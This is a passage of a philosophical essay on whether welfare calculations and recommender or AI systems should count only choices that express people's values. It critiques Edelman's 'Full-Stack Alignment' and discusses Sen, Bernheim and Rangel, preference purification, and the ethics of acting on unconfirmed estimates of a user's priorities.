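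2. Some of her policies are instrumental and others are constitutive.
3. Her constitutive policies are her values.
4. A choice expresses her values only if a constitutive policy guided the search that led to it.
5. Welfare calculations, methods of collective decision and recommender systems should count only choices that express people's values.

It follows that they should count only choices guided by constitutive policies.

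Morris and colleagues' experiments on what comes to mind support much of the first premise. The second premise is too simple, because a policy can be both instrumental and constitutive. Someone may be honest with her friends both because she thinks friendship requires it and because she finds lies hard to keep track of.

Edelman defends the third premise with two everyday uses of "values". People use the word for what feels right and meaningful while they are doing it, such as being creative. They also speak of the values of science, meaning things like intellectual humility rather than whatever scientists do to get tenure. But he excludes visions of how everyone should live. If a campaigner buys only union-made clothes to change the industry, his definition makes her policy instrumental, although most people would say she is acting on her values.

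The fifth premise excludes too much. Hana buys aspirin to relieve a headache, and she would be delighted if it went away by itself. Her policy is instrumental whichever brand she chooses, so her purchases wouldn't count. A welfare calculation that ignored painkillers would leave out a large benefit. Edelman wants to avoid rewarding companies that force people into choices, which is a good reason to distrust forced choices, but most instrumental choices aren't forced.

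### Janet's job

Edelman's test case is Janet, who takes a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says it is the only way her children can eat. If she refused the job, she would feel crushing guilt and might lose custody of her children. She also believes in taking responsibility for her family.

Edelman would first check that taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for her, then ask which options she considered. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, he expects her to have found a wide variety, perhaps including moving in with her sister or training as a nurse. If she was looking for any job that would feed the family, he expects a narrower list, such as six vacancies with an immediate start. He would count her choice as an expression of her values only in the first case. In the second, he thinks she really prefers a situation in which she could choose by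 her values.

An obvious objection is that a mother who takes miserable work so that her children can eat shows very clearly what she values. Her list of options may also be short because a responsible parent with no food in the house looks for the quickest wage. A test based on the variety of options will therefore tend to discount the choices of people with the least time and money.

The question about the clone has a similar problem. Janet would surely let a clone do the job for her, and she might be glad if a relative fed the children for a month, because she cares that they eat. Edelman's questions identify activities that a person wants to do herself but miss results that she values for their own sake. A nurse who washes her hands to protect her patients would happily let a machine sterilise her hands instead, and still value her patients' safety for its own sake.

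Edelman could reply that Janet's choice counts after all, because seeing her children fed is a constitutive policy for her, even if searching through vacancies is only instrumental. But most instrumental policies serve something the person values, and the careful worker may have children to feed too. Whether a choice counts would then depend on how many times the interviewer asked "why?"

Edelman's argument is stronger on how others should not use Janet's choice. She prefers this job to having hungry children, but her employer can't cite that as evidence that the job is good or that she would take it if she had savings. Ignoring her choice would still lose information. If a government thinking of closing the company ignored it, closure would seem to do her no harm, although her children might go hungry. The government could instead keep her ranking of the two options she had and also record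 that she wishes for a third. Edelman suggests asking people whether they wish their situation had been different, but he isn't sure how to include their answers in a welfare calculation.

### The case for deferring to choice

An official who disregards Janet's choice has to choose for her, and he may be guided by his own interests or his own idea of a good life. *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007) states the principle behind deference to choice, that it is better to give a person what he would choose for himself than what someone else would choose for him. This principle doesn't assume that people always choose well. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest that choices may deserve respect just because they are choices, whether or not they reflect some deeper objective.

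People also don't need to be eloquent to make a choice. Edelman admits that his interviews require people to be more introspective and articulate than revealed preference does, and that their results are much harder to verify. A mother who talks fluently about responsibility might have her choice counted, while another who says only "I needed the money" might not. Anyone who wants to replace choice as a measure of welfare must answer this objection.

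Amartya Sen objects that even a well-informed person may knowingly choose what is worse for her. In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he contrasts two people who want to stop the torture of others. One feels sick knowing about the torture, so her motive is sympathy, and she is better off when it stops. The other feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, so her motive is commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that Sen distinguishes both motives from narrow self-interest, in which a person's welfare depends only on goods she enjoys herself.

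Janet may have both of Sen's other motives, sympathy and commitment. If her children's hunger would make her miserable, she is acting partly from sympathy. If she would take the job because it was right, even at the expense of her own well-being, she is also acting from commitment. Her employment record would be the same in either case.

*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists expect one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen proposes a richer structure that includes meta-rankings, in which a person ranks the different orderings she might act on. For example, Janet might rank an ordering that puts her children first above one that puts her own comfort first.

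Commitment creates a problem for Edelman too. He wants to calculate welfare from choices that express values, but a committed choice may express a person's values and still leave her worse off. That choice would have to count differently in a measure of what people stand for than in a measure of how well their lives are going.

False beliefs can also lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them, as Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. If Hana buys Bayer because she wrongly thinks the store brand is dangerous, her purchases show what she prefers given that belief, but she would be better off buying the store brand and saving the money. Hausman still regards preferences as useful evidence of welfare when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. An observer would have to check all three conditions and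 could not confirm any of them from a receipt.

### Setting aside suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule for deferring to people whose choices conflict. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Iris sometimes buys the best coffee and sometimes the cheapest, so the rule ranks neither above the other. But she never pays more for the same coffee, so the rule ranks a cheaper packet above a more expensive one with the same contents. They show that no other rule can draw more conclusions without overruling some of the person's choices.

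If someone's choices often conflict, this rule ranks few of her options. Bernheim and Rangel would therefore leave out "suspect" choices, which people make while misunderstanding what is on offer. They may have failed to notice, remember or predict something, or been slow to learn from experience. For example, American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping in front of a car for this reason is not evidence that they want to be hit.

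Evidence that a choice is suspect can come from psychology, brain research or a simple test of what the person knows. For example, Hana's purchases might be suspect if she failed a quiz about the ingredients of aspirin. An official would then look at what she buys when she understands the labels, rather than choose a tablet for her.

Excluding suspect choices helps with mistakes, but not with the pressure that worries Edelman. Janet and the careful worker fully understand their situations, so their choices would not be excluded.

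Bernheim and Rangel object to letting a person decide in advance which of her choices should count. Suppose that on Sunday a woman chooses fruit for Friday's lunch, but on Friday she wants cake. If we asked her on Sunday which choice to respect, she would be answering just as far ahead of lunch as when she chose the fruit, so her answer couldn't show impartially that the earlier choice is the better guide. She might appreciate her needs more accurately when she is hungry. The same objection applies to asking people which articles they would ideally read.

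### Looking for a rational self

Some economists go further and try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, an approach critics call preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better decisions, describe the ideal chooser as having full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The approach is meant to correct people's mistakes while still respecting their judgement.

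Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They doubt that removing the errors would always leave a single set of preferences. In an earlier experiment they cite, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to double its value, but that doesn't establish whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

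They also describe a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a second man, SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. In that case, correcting Joe's errors would not make his choices depend any less on the display.

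Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what Joe prefers. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe may regret the cake when he looks at his waistline in a mirror, but would have regretted missing it when he was in the cafeteria. Asking him which is his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when we ask.

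This reply also applies to Edelman's interviews. Janet might call her job a trap at the end of a shift and an expression of love while her children eat dinner. An interviewer who spoke to her only once would record one answer and might never learn of the other.

In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden (2015) adds that purification would need a correct way to distribute attention, and he doubts that one exists. Even giving every feature equal attention depends on whether we count slimness as part of health or as a separate feature. This matters for standing priorities because each is partly a habit of attention. Someone who always looks at prices first attends to features unequally, but that doesn't make her priority an error.

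Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If a household pays more than it needs to for exactly the same electricity, we can safely assume it would rather pay less. Hana's aspirin may be a similar case, if the brand makes no difference to how well it works for her.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, offers a more recent criticism that does not assume economists believe in an inner self. Thoma treats purified preferences as those a person ought to have, given her own desires. Suppose a person is choosing between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near the countryside. The standard theory requires her to rank them but doesn't specify how, and her desires may be too vague to settle it. Thoma argues that until she makes them more precise, there may be no fact about which flat is better for her. In that case, nobody could find the ranking with more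 data or better software, because it doesn't exist yet. Thoma points out that Bernheim and Rangel avoid this fallacy because their rule can leave two options unranked.

### The argument in *Full-Stack Alignment*

Edelman and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper about designing AI systems and institutions that fit what people value, that if there is no rational self to consult, somebody has to judge which influences on a choice deserve respect. Because preference data mix values with pressure and addiction, an economist might exclude an addict's choices or ask what she would choose with full information. But he would have to decide what counts as a distorting condition or as full information, and he can't determine that from the preferences alone. After excluding the worst choices, he also still wouldn't know the reasons behind the rest.

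They want models of value to include those reasons. A preference ranking may record that a woman puts health first, but not that she wants to stay well for her children. One of their proposals is to count only criteria that are part of living well, and to exclude criteria such as acquiring wealth that only serve some further end. Other proposals are to connect a value to the situations a person has had to deal with, or to check whether a new value corrects an omission in an old one.

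These proposals also depend on contestable judgements about what is part of living well. Edelman and colleagues accept that they are taking a stance on what values are like, and try to leave open which ones a person should hold. But the two are hard to separate. Someone who thinks thrift is a virtue might see building up savings as part of a good life, and a rule that excluded wealth would misdescribe her values. They admit that their largely theoretical approach has few implementations, so there is little evidence yet that it separates values from pressure better than excluding suspect choices does.

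### Acting on an estimate that nobody has confirmed

Suppose a website estimates a 71 per cent chance that Gus looks for low prices, based on a price limit he once set. It could list cheap coffees first on his next visit. If he would save one minute when the estimate is right and lose two when it is wrong, he would gain time on average, because 0.71 × 1 is more than 0.29 × 2. The site could also hide the expensive coffees. But if missing the coffee he wanted would be as bad to him as losing ten minutes, the same estimate would not justify hiding them, because 0.29 × 10 is more than 0.71 × 1.

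This calculation supports acting on a guess when the action is easy to reverse and the person can see what has happened. It assumes that the site is trying to help him. A company can also use an accurate estimate of someone's priorities against them, and better evidence would make this more profitable but no more acceptable. For example, a shop that knows a customer hardly reacts to prices could stop sending her coupons, and an employer who learned from Janet's searches that she needed work by Friday could offer her less.

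Confirming an estimate is also different from consenting to its use. Janet might agree that she is desperate for work and still not want employers to know. Gus might ask a shopping assistant to surprise him with something he would like, which allows it to act on estimates he has never seen. The person's consent to the use is usually what matters morally, and it means little if she doesn't understand what the estimate is for.

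When software suggests a value and then asks the user to approve it, her agreement is harder to interpret. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what a user would have said herself from suggestions she accepted. One precaution is to ask her an open question before showing her the estimate.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to match its user's preferences. A good human assistant might book an aisle seat because his employer usually chooses one, but would ask before turning down a job for her.

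An observer who thinks someone is making a mistake can often help without deciding for her. As Infante and colleagues explain, Hausman and his fellow philosopher Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion from exploiting flaws in people's decision-making. A pharmacist can tell Hana that both brands contain the same drug and leave the decision to her. But if he moves Bayer to the bottom shelf, hoping that she won't notice it, he relies on her inattention, even if he is right that she would be better off with the store brand.

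Some people can neither confirm an estimate nor consent to its use. For young children and people with dementia, whose choices may all be suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who are able to decide. They acknowledge that this is paternalistic. It also depends on finding people who are similar in the ways that matter.

Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but her answers were inconsistent. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed correcting such answers for known biases and basing the choice on the corrected preferences. Infante and colleagues doubt that the patient ever held those corrected preferences.

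The doctor still has to choose a treatment, and the patient's answers are a better starting point than his own tastes. If her answers favour the same treatment whichever biases he corrects for, he has good reason to choose it. If they don't, he should admit that he is using his own judgement. Once she is well enough to decide, he should ask her, even though her answer may differ from the one she would have given before she fell ill.
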